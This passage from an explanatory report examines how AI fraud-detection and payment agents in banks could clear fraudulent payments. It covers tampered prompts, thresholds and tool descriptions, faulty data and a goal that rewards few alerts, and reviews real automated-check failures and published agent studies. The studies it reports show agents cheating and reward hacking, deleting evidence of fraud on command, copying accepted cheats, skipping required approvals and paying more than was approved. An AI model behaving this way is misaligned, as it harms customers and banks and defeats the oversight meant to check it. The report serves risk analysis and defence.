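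### Changed prompts, thresholds or software

A fraud-detection agent also depends on settings that its operators can change, including its prompt (the bank's standing instructions), its thresholds and the software tools it uses. To change them, an attacker needs an administrator's access, help from an employee or control of a supplier. Most criminals have none of these, but an attacker who has one can affect every payment, or only payments to certain accounts.

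An attacker's change to the threshold can look like an improvement. If an attacker raised the threshold from 75 to 90 at the invented bank described earlier, the bank would miss twice as much fraud but make 10,000 fewer false declines, so customers would complain less and analysts would have less work. Staff would see those benefits at once, while reports of the extra fraud might take weeks to arrive.

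An attacker can also redirect an agent in a less obvious way, by rewriting the tool descriptions it reads to decide when and how to use each tool. This doesn't require changing the agent's prompt. Srivastava and Paul's detector flagged 35% of the sessions in which someone had rewritten a payment agent's tool descriptions. They also provide an audit that examines an agent's model, prompt and tool descriptions before it handles any payments.

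An attacker could also compromise an agent that recommends thresholds or writes detection rules, such as Feedzai's Farol or Cleafy's Nyx, and use it to weaken the fraud-detection agent through a change that looks like routine maintenance in the records. Unless the change looks routine, this is one of the easier routes to investigate, provided that the bank has a complete log of changes that the attacker cannot edit. The false clearances continue until the bank restores the earlier settings.

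### Missing or faulty data

An agent can investigate properly and still reach the wrong conclusion if its data are missing or out of date. Suppose the service that supplies account histories fails and returns an empty record instead of an error. The account then looks like a new customer's, and the agent may find nothing unusual about the payment because it has no past behaviour to compare it with.

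Srivastava and Paul explain why this is hard to make safe. A check that needs only the payment itself, such as whether the amount exceeds a limit, can stop any payment with missing information, but a check that relies on past behaviour would turn away every new customer if it did the same. Banks can reduce the problem by making their systems distinguish between customers who have no history and customers whose history failed to load.

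Data can also be missing all the time without anyone noticing. In the real payment records that Srivastava and Paul used, every settled payment had an identifier for the agent that made it, but only 0.47% had one for the session. A detector that grouped payments by session would work well in a test where every record had that field, but would have almost no session data to use in practice.

Any of this can happen without an attacker, though one could cause an outage or exploit it. The fault affects every payment that depends on the missing data and lasts until someone repairs it. A complete outage should be easy to notice because the number of empty records jumps, but it is much harder to notice a feed that keeps delivering last week's data.

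### A goal that rewards few alerts

A bank can also cause false clearances by giving its agent the wrong goal. Every alert takes up an analyst's time and may annoy an honest customer, so the bank has a reason to reward the agent for raising fewer of them. The agent described in *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026), which looks for fraud in insurance, has a goal of this type. It maximises

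expected frauds flagged − *μ* × expected honest cases flagged,

where *μ* is the penalty for a false alarm. Flagging a case with probability *p* of being fraudulent adds *p* − *μ*(1 − *p*) to the total. The agent therefore gains by flagging it only if

*p* > *μ* / (1 + *μ*).

If *μ* is 0.01, the cut-off is about 1%, as in the earlier calculation of when a bank should stop a payment. If *μ* is 1, the cut-off is 50%, and the agent clears a payment that it estimates is 49% likely to be fraudulent. The agent is doing what the bank asked, and nobody has tampered with it. The formula also counts cases rather than money, so it gives a missed fraud of €40,000 the same weight as one of €40.

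The false clearances are spread across all the borderline cases and continue until the bank changes the agent's goal. Anyone who can see the agent's settings can find the cause, but a bank that wanted fewer alerts may have no reason to check them.

### Could an agent cheat?

Even an agent with a sensible goal might take shortcuts. Given 200 alerts to investigate, it could close some without opening the customer's records and write plausible conclusions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the source of the prompt-injection results above, also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and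 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These tasks did not involve fraud detection, so a rate of 4.1% does not mean that an agent would leave 41 of every 1,000 alerts unexamined. In one task, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, had a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the differences between the best and worst models are far larger than this uncertainty, so a bank has good reason to test for cheating before it chooses a model.

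Models have also cheated outside Gray Swan's tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes models that broke the rules of cybersecurity tests without being prompted to cheat. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

A study closer to fraud detection is more encouraging. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), seven AI models and a group of human advisers assessed investments, some of them fraudulent. When the investor's request was slanted towards a favourable answer, the humans endorsed 14.1% of the fraudulent investments and the models endorsed none. But an investor has no authority over the adviser. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested a scenario in which the head of a company told AI agents to delete messages containing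 evidence of fraud. Some agents refused and others complied.

Performance targets might have a similar effect. AI agents in *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market, showed no misconduct when their only instruction was to maximise net income, but many workplaces set harder targets. *EAIR* (2026) describes a test in which agents pay compensation to customers under mild or strong pressure to meet a performance target, and the payment records show whether they have exceeded a cap. A bank could adapt this by giving its agent the same alerts with and without a target for closing them, then checking which records the agent opened.

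A fraud-detection agent could therefore plausibly cheat and clear fraudulent payments, but none of these tests measured how often this happens. A badly chosen goal is a more certain danger, because the agent can let fraud through just by following it.

### Scope, duration and visibility

The more payments a failure affects, the easier it is to notice. The payment firm in the earlier example faces 500 frauds a day, of which 50 normally get through. If the agent cleared all 500, the firm would soon notice. A criminal who got five extra frauds through each day would be much harder to detect, because a daily count that averages 50 typically varies by about seven in either direction by chance (√50 ≈ 7). Total losses are therefore a poor way to detect failures in which the agent clears only chosen payments.

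| Route | Payments cleared | Duration | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments shaped to look normal | Those the criminal shapes | Until the detector changes | Low, apart from failed attempts |
| Corrupted training data or labels | Chosen victims, or many payments if many labels are wrong | Until the bank retrains on clean data | Low if targeted |
| Hidden instructions | Usually one case | Longer if the text enters memory or shared documents | Medium: the text stays on file |
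| Stolen credentials | Any the attacker chooses | Until the bank revokes them | Medium: no investigation matches the clearance |
| Altered messages | Those whose messages the attacker can change | Until the bank secures the connection | High, but only if the bank compares both agents' records |
| Changed prompt, threshold or software | All or chosen payments | Until the bank restores the settings | High if the change log is intact |
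| Missing or faulty data | All that depend on the data | Until someone repairs the feed | High for an outage, low for old data |
| Goal that rewards few alerts | Borderline cases | Until the bank changes the goal | Low: fewer alerts look like success |
| Cheating by the agent | Unpredictable | As long as the agent keeps doing it | Low unless the bank checks which records it opened |

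## What happened when automated checks failed in real payment systems?

No bank or regulator appears to have publicly reported a loss caused by a compromised AI fraud-detection agent. Banks have used such agents only briefly, so the closest evidence comes from older software that did similar work. At PayPal, Metro Bank and Starling Bank, automated checks failed without an attack. At Bangladesh Bank, thieves tampered with the records that would have shown staff the theft.

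### PayPal's missing filter

When a German customer pays with PayPal, PayPal often collects the money from the customer's bank by direct debit. A security system normally removes debits that look fraudulent before PayPal sends the rest to the banks. heise online's *Paypal* relays a report in the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that this filter failed "completely or for the most part" in late August 2025. PayPal kept sending debits, apparently unchecked. Engineers call this failing open, which means that payments go through when the check is unavailable.

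According to KPMG's *Zahlungsdienstleister-Störung* (2026), which describes the incident without naming PayPal, the filter was down from Friday evening to Monday morning. That Monday, 25 August, fraud systems at several banks detected irregularities. Bayerische Landesbank, Hessische Landesbank and DZ Bank, which processes payments for Germany's cooperative banks, were among those that responded by blocking all PayPal debits, including legitimate ones.

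The Süddeutsche Zeitung put the blocked payments at more than €10 billion, without specifying its sources. A banking source told Reuters the total was somewhere from hundreds of millions to billions of euros, according to Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*. KPMG also gives a figure of more than €10 billion, but uses it for the unchecked debits that reached the banks and does not explain where it comes from.

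None of these figures measures fraud, and the highest, €10 billion, is hard to reconcile with the size of PayPal's business. PayPal handled $458 billion of payments worldwide that quarter, or about $5 billion a day, according to Commersant (2025). At the time, €10 billion was worth $11.7 billion, so the blocked German debits alone would have equalled more than two days of PayPal's worldwide volume. The total may be so high because it included debits for absurd amounts. KPMG reports single debits of several hundred million euros, and 30 debits of €300 million would come to €9 billion.

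PayPal has not published the value of the fraudulent debits. Its worldwide losses on transactions and credit rose 37% that quarter, or by about $130 million, to $483 million. Commersant attributes the rise mainly to more fraud. Even if the German failure caused the entire increase, that would be only about 1% of the reported €10 billion. The comparison is rough because other losses may have fallen, and banks may have borne some of the cost or PayPal may have recorded some of it in a later quarter. Chief executive Alex Chriss did not mention the failure in his opening remarks on PayPal's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

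#### Why the banks reacted late

PayPal's failure did not disable the banks' checks, which ran on the banks' own systems, but the banks still took until Monday to respond. KPMG says banks had set up their monitoring to find individual oddities, such as an unusual amount for one customer. They had too few rules for a sudden surge from a single large sender, faulty data across a series of payments, or implausibly large consumer debits. Many banks also ran their monitoring in batches on working days, and mostly had nobody reviewing the alerts at weekends. According to KPMG, the full extent of the problem became visible only on Monday evening, and banks could not analyse it until Tuesday.

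KPMG concludes that the industry relied heavily on the filters of payment firms like PayPal. A bank that expects debits to arrive already checked has less reason to look for large numbers of bad ones. Its own check can therefore be weak when the first one fails, even if the two are technically separate.

The banks also had more time than they would have had with instant transfers, because direct debits are slower and the European scheme generally gives consumers eight weeks to claim a refund.

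#### The cost of blocking everything

The block protected customers' accounts but left retailers unpaid. PayPal handles almost 30% of German online sales, according to EHI Retail Institute figures cited in heise online's *Paypal payment blocks have a lasting effect*. The retail group Otto suspended PayPal payments, and Hessische Landesbank checked individual payments by hand to avoid booking them twice.

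PayPal's software also wrongly treated blocked debits as a sign that customers' bank accounts were short of money. PayPal showed these customers a negative PayPal balance and said it would try to collect the money again, with a bank fee. Criminals then used the confusion to try to steal customers' login details, as heise online's *Paypal problems still not over* reported.

Accounts differ on how quickly payments returned to normal. Germany's savings banks association said PayPal payments were working normally for its members' customers on Tuesday, according to The Paypers (2025). But heise online could not complete a payment through one savings bank that evening, and customers reported that banks had rejected debits up to Wednesday. PayPal's help page mentioned delays for "a small number of accounts", as quoted in TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’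 in transactions*. The company later said the problem had affected less than 5% of its roughly 30 million active German users, which could mean almost 1.5 million people.

PayPal eventually blamed a "human programming error" that took effect with a software update, according to heise online's *Paypal disruptions*. KPMG wrote that there was no indication of human error, but PayPal is better placed to know. PayPal's European regulator, based in Luxembourg, said at the time that it saw no major disruption requiring it to intervene. Neither it nor its German counterpart appears to have published findings since.

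### Metro Bank's unmonitored transactions

At Metro Bank in the UK, the software that monitored customers' transactions for money laundering worked, but many transactions never reached it, so suspicious activity could continue unseen. The software did not decide whether a payment could go ahead, so this failure did not release money to thieves. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, fined the bank £16,675,200 for the failure in November 2024.

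The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Metro Bank traces most of the problem to one mistake with dates. The bank began using its transaction monitoring system on 6 June 2016. Each day, other software collected customer, account and transaction records and sent them to the system. If a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, the software left out the account record because it carried a date the software was not looking for. The monitoring system then rejected the account's transactions because it did not recognise the account, and it kept rejecting them until the account record was updated.

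The mistake affected about 166,000 accounts and left more than 46.5 million transactions, worth over £31.5 billion, unmonitored. Including other data faults, the bank failed to monitor at least 60.5 million transactions between June 2016 and December 2020, about 6% of the total by number. They were worth over £51 billion, or 7.6% by value. The mistake specifically affected accounts that customers had used immediately after opening them, which might include some that criminals had opened for a single purpose.

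#### Warnings that went nowhere

Metro Bank found the mistake on 17 April 2019, almost three years after the monitoring system went live, while testing an upgrade to its core banking system. Staff had noticed symptoms much earlier. The monitoring system put rejected records in folders and listed the reasons, but the bank had no regular process for reviewing them. In January 2018 a committee that included senior managers agreed to review the issue, then removed the decision from its minutes because the concern had "not yet been substantiated". The committee did not discuss the issue again until after the bank found the mistake.

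An internal report in April 2018 warned that records might "fail silently". It also showed how easily a bank can pick a reassuring statistic. Only 0.48% of customers were missing from the system, but the system had rejected 10.8% of transactions in March 2018. Some of these rejections were harmless because they were internal transactions that did not need monitoring. The bank did not remove internal transactions from the feed until December 2020, and only then could it clearly see how many customer transactions the system was rejecting.

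The bank corrected the date mistake in July 2019, and rejected transaction records fell from 1,352,665 that month to 438 in August. But the bank had no ongoing check that all the records were arriving, and it confirmed only after 2020 that the correction had worked.

#### What a daily count can miss

In December 2020 Metro Bank began comparing, every day, the number of records sent to the monitoring system with the number that the system had accepted or rejected. If no records go missing on the way, then

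records sent = records accepted + records rejected.

When the totals differ, the financial crime team receives an email. The FCA considers that an effective comparison of this kind from the start could have revealed the mistake sooner.

However, a matching total does not prove that the system is monitoring everything. If a bank sends a million records and the system rejects 60,000 of them, the totals still match. The bank also has to count rejections and compare what it sent with what it should have sent. Metro Bank's missing account records had never entered the feed.

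The bank later re-examined the affected customers' accounts, which produced 15,108 alerts, 153 new suspicious activity reports and 43 account-closure notices. It had already filed 1,403 suspicious activity reports about customers in this group, so other controls, or monitoring of their other accounts, had caught some of the activity. An audit found a coding error in the re-examination itself, and the additional work that followed produced nearly a third of the alerts.

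### Starling Bank's short list

Starling Bank, which now uses an AI agent to investigate money-laundering alerts, had an earlier automated check that compared individual customers with only 39 of the 3,088 people on the UK sanctions list, or 1.3%. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Starling attributes this to a configuration error that limited the check to listed people with UK citizenship or residency.

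Starling discovered the error on 30 January 2023, five and a half years after it began on 20 July 2017. Compliance staff reviewing the bank's sanctions controls found that the system had produced no sanctions alerts about individual customers since 1 July 2022. Seven months without even a false match should have looked odd at a bank that by then had about 3.5 million customers, but Starling did not compile figures on alert volumes.

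It also had no formal method for testing the system, and no record of any tests at installation or later. Checking whether the system recognised a few listed people from outside the UK could have exposed the error in 2017.

The FCA had spotted part of the problem nearly two years before the discovery. In March 2021 it wrote to Starling that the bank was screening customers only against records of people known to live in the UK or have links to it, although the bank's own policy was to screen more widely. The FCA also noted that Starling had accepted, with little explanation, the risk of opening an account for a sanctioned person whose move to the UK was not yet known to other authorities. Starling did not correct the configuration until February 2023.

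When Starling rescreened its existing customers that month, it received about 48,000 alerts in two weeks. Most were probably false matches, since the FCA mentions only that at least one sanctioned person had opened an account during the four years it examined. The bank had also been screening payments with a tool designed for customers, and a separate review of almost four million past payments found potential sanctions breaches.

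Starling Bank (2024) accepted the FCA's findings and apologised. The fine of £28,959,426 covered both the screening error and a separate failure, in which the bank opened accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and ordered payments from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They used the Bangladeshi bank's own connection to SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. The US Department of Justice described the theft in a 2018 criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a programmer it accused of working for the North Korean government.

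The thieves sent 35 instructions for a total of about $951 million. The New York Fed carried out only five, worth $101 million. Of that, $81 million reached a bank in the Philippines, and banks in Sri Lanka stopped the other $20 million. The thieves obtained about 9% of what they had tried to take.

Bangladesh Bank's staff could not see the fraudulent payments because the thieves had installed software to hide them. BAE Systems, a defence and security company, analysed the software in *Two bytes to $951m* (2016). The software could delete records of these transfers from the bank's local SWIFT database and interfere with the confirmations that the bank printed. Staff who compared the database with the printouts might have found no discrepancy, because the thieves controlled the computer that produced both.

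The theft began on a Thursday evening, just before the Bangladeshi weekend. The printer was not working on Friday, but staff assumed it was an ordinary fault and did not realize what had happened until later in the weekend. By then it was also the weekend in New York, and Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines.

Other institutions stopped most of the money, partly by luck. The instructions carried valid SWIFT credentials, so authentication did not expose them. Reuters reported in *How the New York Fed fumbled over the Bangladesh Bank cyber-heist* (2016) that the payments drew attention because "Jupiter", part of the Philippine branch's address, was also in the name of an unrelated shipping company under US sanctions. The transfer to Sri Lanka raised suspicion partly because the thieves had misspelled "foundation" in the recipient's name.

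Neither of these checks depended on Bangladesh Bank's records, so the thieves' software could not affect them. But if the Philippine branch had been on another street, the New York Fed might have paid many more of the instructions, and a bank should not expect to be that lucky again.

#### SWIFT's separate reports

Later in 2016, SWIFT introduced Daily Validation Reports, which give a bank a second record of its payment messages. SWIFT compiles the reports from its network traffic and delivers them through a channel separate from the bank's payment system. They summarise the messages a bank has sent and received, and highlight unusual activity such as large payments or new combinations of senders and recipients. An attacker who has altered the bank's local records cannot use that access to change SWIFT's copy.

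A report like this would have shown Bangladesh Bank the hidden instructions even while its printer was not working. It would have come too late to stop the New York Fed from making the first payments, but much of the money stayed in the Philippine accounts for several days, so an earlier warning could have helped if someone had read the report over the weekend.

The reports would help less against a compromised fraud-detection agent. If that agent wrongly clears a payment and the payment agent then orders it, the bank's records and SWIFT's will agree that the payment took place. A separate record can expose a hidden or altered payment, but finding a false clearance requires someone to examine the payment itself.

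### How the failures came to light

The failures at PayPal and Bangladesh Bank came to light within days, and those at Metro Bank and Starling took years.

| Case | What failed | Time until discovery | What caught it | Did that check share data or systems with the failed one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PayPal | Filter for fraudulent direct debits | About two and a half days | Fraud checks at the customers' banks | No, but the banks had relied on PayPal's filtering |
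| Metro Bank | Data feed to money-laundering monitoring | Two years and ten months | Testing of an upgrade to another system | Partly: the other system supplied the feed's data |
| Starling Bank | Screening against the sanctions list | Five and a half years | The bank's own review | Yes: staff examined the failed system and its lack of alerts |
| Bangladesh Bank | The bank's own payment records | Up to about two days | Checks at other banks, which stopped most of the money | No |

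Outside checks caught failures faster than internal ones in these cases. Their independence clearly helped, but the failures they caught were also harder to overlook. German banks received a flood of implausible debits, and $101 million left Bangladesh Bank's account. At Metro Bank and Starling, no customers complained of losing money through the failure, and money launderers and sanctioned people have good reason to keep quiet when a bank doesn't notice them.

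Payment fraud lies somewhere between the two, because its victims often complain, but sometimes only after months. The delays at Metro Bank and Starling are therefore poor estimates of how long a faulty fraud-detection agent would go unnoticed, though they are better evidence of what banks neglect to measure.

Metro Bank's experience also shows that large failures can be hard to notice. Its system missed tens of millions of transactions, but the bank was not routinely counting them. Starling could have seen that its weekly alerts were at zero just by graphing them.

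This comparison cannot include undiscovered failures, and firms may not have disclosed others that they found and fixed. The four cases also differ from the attack that most concerns banks using AI agents. PayPal's filter, Metro Bank's data feed and Starling's screening failed by accident, across broad groups of payments or customers, and the thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank took an enormous sum in one night. Someone who had compromised a fraud-detection agent would have no reason to draw attention with a payment of several hundred million euros.

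## Does a payment agent notice when a clearance is wrong?

A false clearance does harm only if the payment agent acts on it, and an agent built on a language model could in principle notice that a payment looks odd and refuse it. *MASTRIKE* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of this. When two supporting agents in a simulated bank were compromised, the system carried out harmful payment operations in 57.5% to 95% of tasks, depending on the model, even though the other agents had not been compromised.

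### Trusting another agent's report

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models false information and counted how often it reached their answers. In one task, the model had to summarise three documents using only a second agent's five-sentence summary of each. The researchers had replaced one main claim with a false one. In other tasks, the false information came from a web search or a program that did arithmetic.

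A model may have no way to detect that a report is wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore also looked separately at the items the model had got right without help.

| Source of the false information | Model repeated it | Model repeated it on items it had got right alone |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Arithmetic program | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Second agent's summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
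| Second agent's report on a long document | 94.7% | 91.9% |

The last row comes from a follow-up in which the model had to answer questions about the document. The model could leave a false claim out of a summary, but had to accept or contradict it when answering questions, which may explain the much higher figure. A payment agent similarly has to either pay or refuse.

Most of the 14 models were small or cheap. Four stronger ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, took only the web-search test. They repeated the false information about half the time overall, and 33% to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly on their own.

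Some models detected the problem but still gave the false answer. When two Qwen models repeated the arithmetic program's false result, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and contained the correct number in 64% to 73%. Across the search and arithmetic tasks, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false information included a warning to the user.

A false clearance is also hard to spot because it looks like any other clearance. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) interfered with the tools of six models during tasks such as booking travel. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They did the same in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so a wrong value raised the rate by about 32 percentage points. Telling the models to check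 each result did not help. These were older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, and current ones may do better.

A payment agent may be especially likely to defer to another agent on fraud. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models conform to other agents' answers most on the tasks they find hardest. Fraud is hard to judge, which is why a bank uses a separate agent to detect it. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that labelling an answer as coming from an authority makes models more likely to choose it, whether it is right or wrong.

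### Warnings that get lost on the way

The fraud-detection agent might write that an invoice may be paid, but that it could not confirm the supplier's new account number. If another program shortens this to "payment authorised", the payment agent never receives that warning.

In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) asked 11 models to approve or refuse 40 risky actions, such as paying a $9,800 invoice with no matching purchase order. Each action came with a note that either described the authorisation as another agent's unverified claim or simply stated that the action was authorised. Removing the warning that the claim was unverified raised approvals from 5% to 60% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5 14B and from 6% to 98.5% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Several other models approved most of the actions even with the warning.

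This can happen without an attack. When Hu passed the notes through an ordinary summariser and a memory program, three models approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions, compared with at most 5% when they saw the original warning. Most of his models were small, so a bank should not expect the same rates. But a more capable payment agent would also be unable to consider a warning it never received.

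### Suspecting fraud and paying anyway

A payment agent that can see more than the clearance might still find signs of fraud. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave when such signs are visible. They built working copies of 363 reported scam websites and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. Every site displayed a sign of the fraud before the final step. On one site, the agent had to send a $150 deposit to a private owner, and the site stated that the deposit would not count towards the rent. No real money moved, and the researchers judged each attempt by the site's record of the agent's actions, not by what the agent wrote.

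Across six models, agents took the harmful final step in between 11% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of attempts. After voicing a concern, agents still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 episodes involving payments (23%), but in only 3 of 360 involving credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for the model, the language and the position of the warning sign. The two groups of scams also differ in other ways, so the gap does not prove that agents are careless with money as such. It is still a concern for banks, because a payment agent's job is to send money.

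When Wu and colleagues asked the same agents directly whether a site was a scam, the agents identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them. So ignorance of scams does not seem to be the main problem, though the question itself may have made the agents check more carefully.

The agents' explanations are of limited use in understanding why some paid and others refused. Of 354 deceived agents that expressed a concern, 317 cited the user's request to justify going ahead. But in 1,230 of the 1,700 episodes where agents stopped and gave a warning, they said the user's request did not cover the website's terms. On 105 tasks, different models named the same main concern and made opposite decisions. A reason that accompanies both decisions cannot explain the difference between them, and a model's account of its decision may leave out what actually caused it.

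Changing one thing and rerunning the task is a better way to find a cause. Wu and colleagues did this with three of the models. Adding a sentence warning that some websites may be scams cut the deception rate by 24 percentage points and the task completion rate on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible changed the deception rate by only 1 point.

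A payment agent at a bank would probably catch a smaller share of frauds than these agents did. It may see little more than an amount, a payee and a clearance, whereas the websites deliberately displayed the evidence. And if agents treat a customer's request as permission to proceed despite signs of fraud they have detected, a specialist's clearance could well have a stronger effect, although nobody has measured that.

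Agents also struggle when judging fraud is their main task. In *FraudBench*, four banking agents each had one attempt at 107 cases in which simulated callers tried to commit fraud, and they handled between 49% and 65% of the cases safely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar failure to act on evidence in Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents. In 90% of its failed runs, the system did not use available evidence that contradicted the error. When it did detect a problem, it did not respond effectively.

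### Skipping a required step

A payment agent may also pay without waiting for an approval. Checking only whether the payment arrived will not reveal the missing step. *Beyond Task Success* (Huang, Chua and Wang, 2026) therefore compares the order in which agents handed work to one another with the order the designers intended. Huang works at Mastercard.

Their test system passes each purchase among several agents in ten handovers, one of which returns the purchase to an agent that asks the customer to confirm. The score combines two fractions:

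*R* = correct handovers made / handovers expected

*P* = correct handovers made / all handovers made

score = 2*RP* / (*R* + *P*)

An agent that skips the confirmation makes eight of the ten expected handovers, all correct. Its recall (*R*) is 8/10, its precision (*P*) is 8/8 and its F1 score is 88.9%, although the payment goes through.

Huang and colleagues ran 18 models through 90,000 tasks, a quarter of them payments. Ten models sometimes skipped the confirmation. GPT-4.1 completed all 1,250 of its payments but scored 99.96% on average. Each skipped confirmation lowers a payment's score by 11.1 points, so that average implies GPT-4.1 skipped it in four or five payments, or about 0.36%. The other eight models, including GPT-5.2, never skipped it in the test, but their true rate could still be as high as about 0.24%.

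At the invented firm with a million payments a day, GPT-4.1's rate would mean about 3,600 payments without confirmation. If confirmation were skipped at random, only about two of the day's 500 frauds would be among them. But in the experiment the skips followed direct requests such as "Process my payment", so the average rate is a poor guide to payments that customers request that way.

Three of four newer models did much worse in a more demanding test. In *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), the models worked in a simulated bank where an employee could revise instructions along the way. Certain payments needed approval for a specific amount, and submitting a request did not count as approval. In the nine tasks that Rupawalla audited for this rule, Gemini 4 Argon broke it in 17 of the 64 attempts in which it made a payment, GPT-6.1 Sol in 13 of 63 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11 of 61. Grok 4.7 never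 broke it in 67 attempts.

Some of these violations were small, such as five payments by GPT-6.1 Sol that were $20.47 below the approved amount. But in 31 of the 255 attempts (12%), the agent acted without any approval. In another case, Gemini read that a revised request was still pending and transferred $51,800 when it had permission for only $43,650. Instructing the agents to obtain approval first was not enough to ensure that they did.

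Grok's clean record in Rupawalla's experiment is surprising because the same model cheated in about half of its runs in Gray Swan's tests. Grok also played the simulated employee in Rupawalla's experiment, which might have helped it. A bank cannot assume that a model's result in one test will hold for its own payment process.

### Copying what the system accepted

In a bank with many payment agents, one agent may see which payments the fraud-detection agent has cleared for others. If the payment agent sees that a payment broke a rule and went through, it may conclude that the rule does not matter.

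In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this kind of imitation in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. He preregistered the design and predictions before collecting the data. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules required them to report the fault and forbade code that merely produced the answer the test expected. Most experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

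7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record copied it. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

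Seeing an accepted cheat may have worked as permission to cheat, but the record also showed agents how to get past a test that no legitimate solution could pass. A clearance gives a payment agent permission but no new method, so the effect could be weaker in a bank. The model also matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, found much less imitation in a similar experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. She told the agents that another agent had broken a rule by altering a protected test, and none of them did the same in 104 attempts. When they received a forged message granting permission, agents altered the test in 3 of 52 attempts. These samples are small, but the second result is more relevant to payments, because a false clearance also gives an agent permission it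 should not have. When Zhang's agents worked in teams, they usually checked a teammate's claim against the files before acting on it. A payment agent can do that only if it has access to the evidence behind the clearance.

### If the payment agent is ordinary software

A bank can execute payments with a conventional program, rather than a language model, that pays whenever a valid clearance arrives. ScamWorld and Vaid's experiments then have little relevance to the payment agent, because a conventional program has no suspicions to override and does not imitate neighbouring agents. It also won't skip a confirmation because of how a customer phrased a request, unless a programmer made a mistake. But it will execute every false clearance that meets its rules, including any that a language model might have questioned.

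Conventional software is better at enforcing a rule once someone has written it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a test in which tools returned results that looked successful but did not answer the request. A fixed program that checked each result and decided what to do with those that failed cut wrong answers from 74.0% to 1.7% across seven open models, and from 70.2% to 0.5% across three leading ones. However, the system answered only 67% of tasks when a quarter of the results were faulty. In payments, some of the unanswered tasks would be legitimate payments that the bank delayed or declined.

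Software outside the payment agent can also enforce spending limits, and *APort Vault* (2026) treats such outside checks as a separate safeguard from the model's own refusals. Like the customer limits described earlier, these spending limits cap the loss but do not detect the fraud. Under a limit of €20,000 a day, a criminal who takes €400 a day could continue for months.

A program that compared each payment with the recorded approval could have blocked all 41 violations in Rupawalla's bank, because each payment either had no approval or differed from the approved amount. It would not have blocked a fraudulent payment that matched a false clearance.

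## How much protection does a second AI check add?

A bank can catch a false clearance only by examining the payment again. Suppose it adds a second AI agent and releases the money only if both agents clear the payment. If each agent misses 10% of fraud and their errors are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. The payment firm in the earlier example faces 500 frauds a day, so the number that get through would fall from 50 to 5.

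Two AI agents are unlikely to be that independent, because a fraud that looks ordinary to one will often look ordinary to the other. The correlation *r* measures the overlap. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both agents miss exactly the same frauds. If each agent misses a share *m* of all fraud, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the extra overlap, which is at most *m*(1 − *m*) because two agents cannot jointly miss more fraud than either misses alone. If *m* is 10% and *r* is 0.3, both agents miss 1% + 2.7% = 3.7% of fraud, or 18 or 19 frauds a day instead of the 5 expected by chance. If *r* is 0.5, both miss 27 or 28 a day.

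The second agent in this example catches 90% of all fraud but only 63% of the fraud that gets past the first. A weaker check that missed 30% of all fraud would do better if its errors were independent of the first agent's, because the pair would then miss only 3%, or 15 frauds a day. Overall accuracy can therefore be misleading when a bank chooses a second check, and the bank needs to know how much of the fraud missed by the first check the second would catch.

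Even a correlated second check can add fewer false declines per extra fraud caught than a stricter threshold. At the invented bank described earlier, lowering the threshold added 50 false declines for each extra fraud caught. Adding a second check as good as the first, with *r* at 0.3, would cut the miss rate from 40% to 23% and add at most 2,000 false declines, or about 12 for each extra fraud caught.

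### Why each further check catches less

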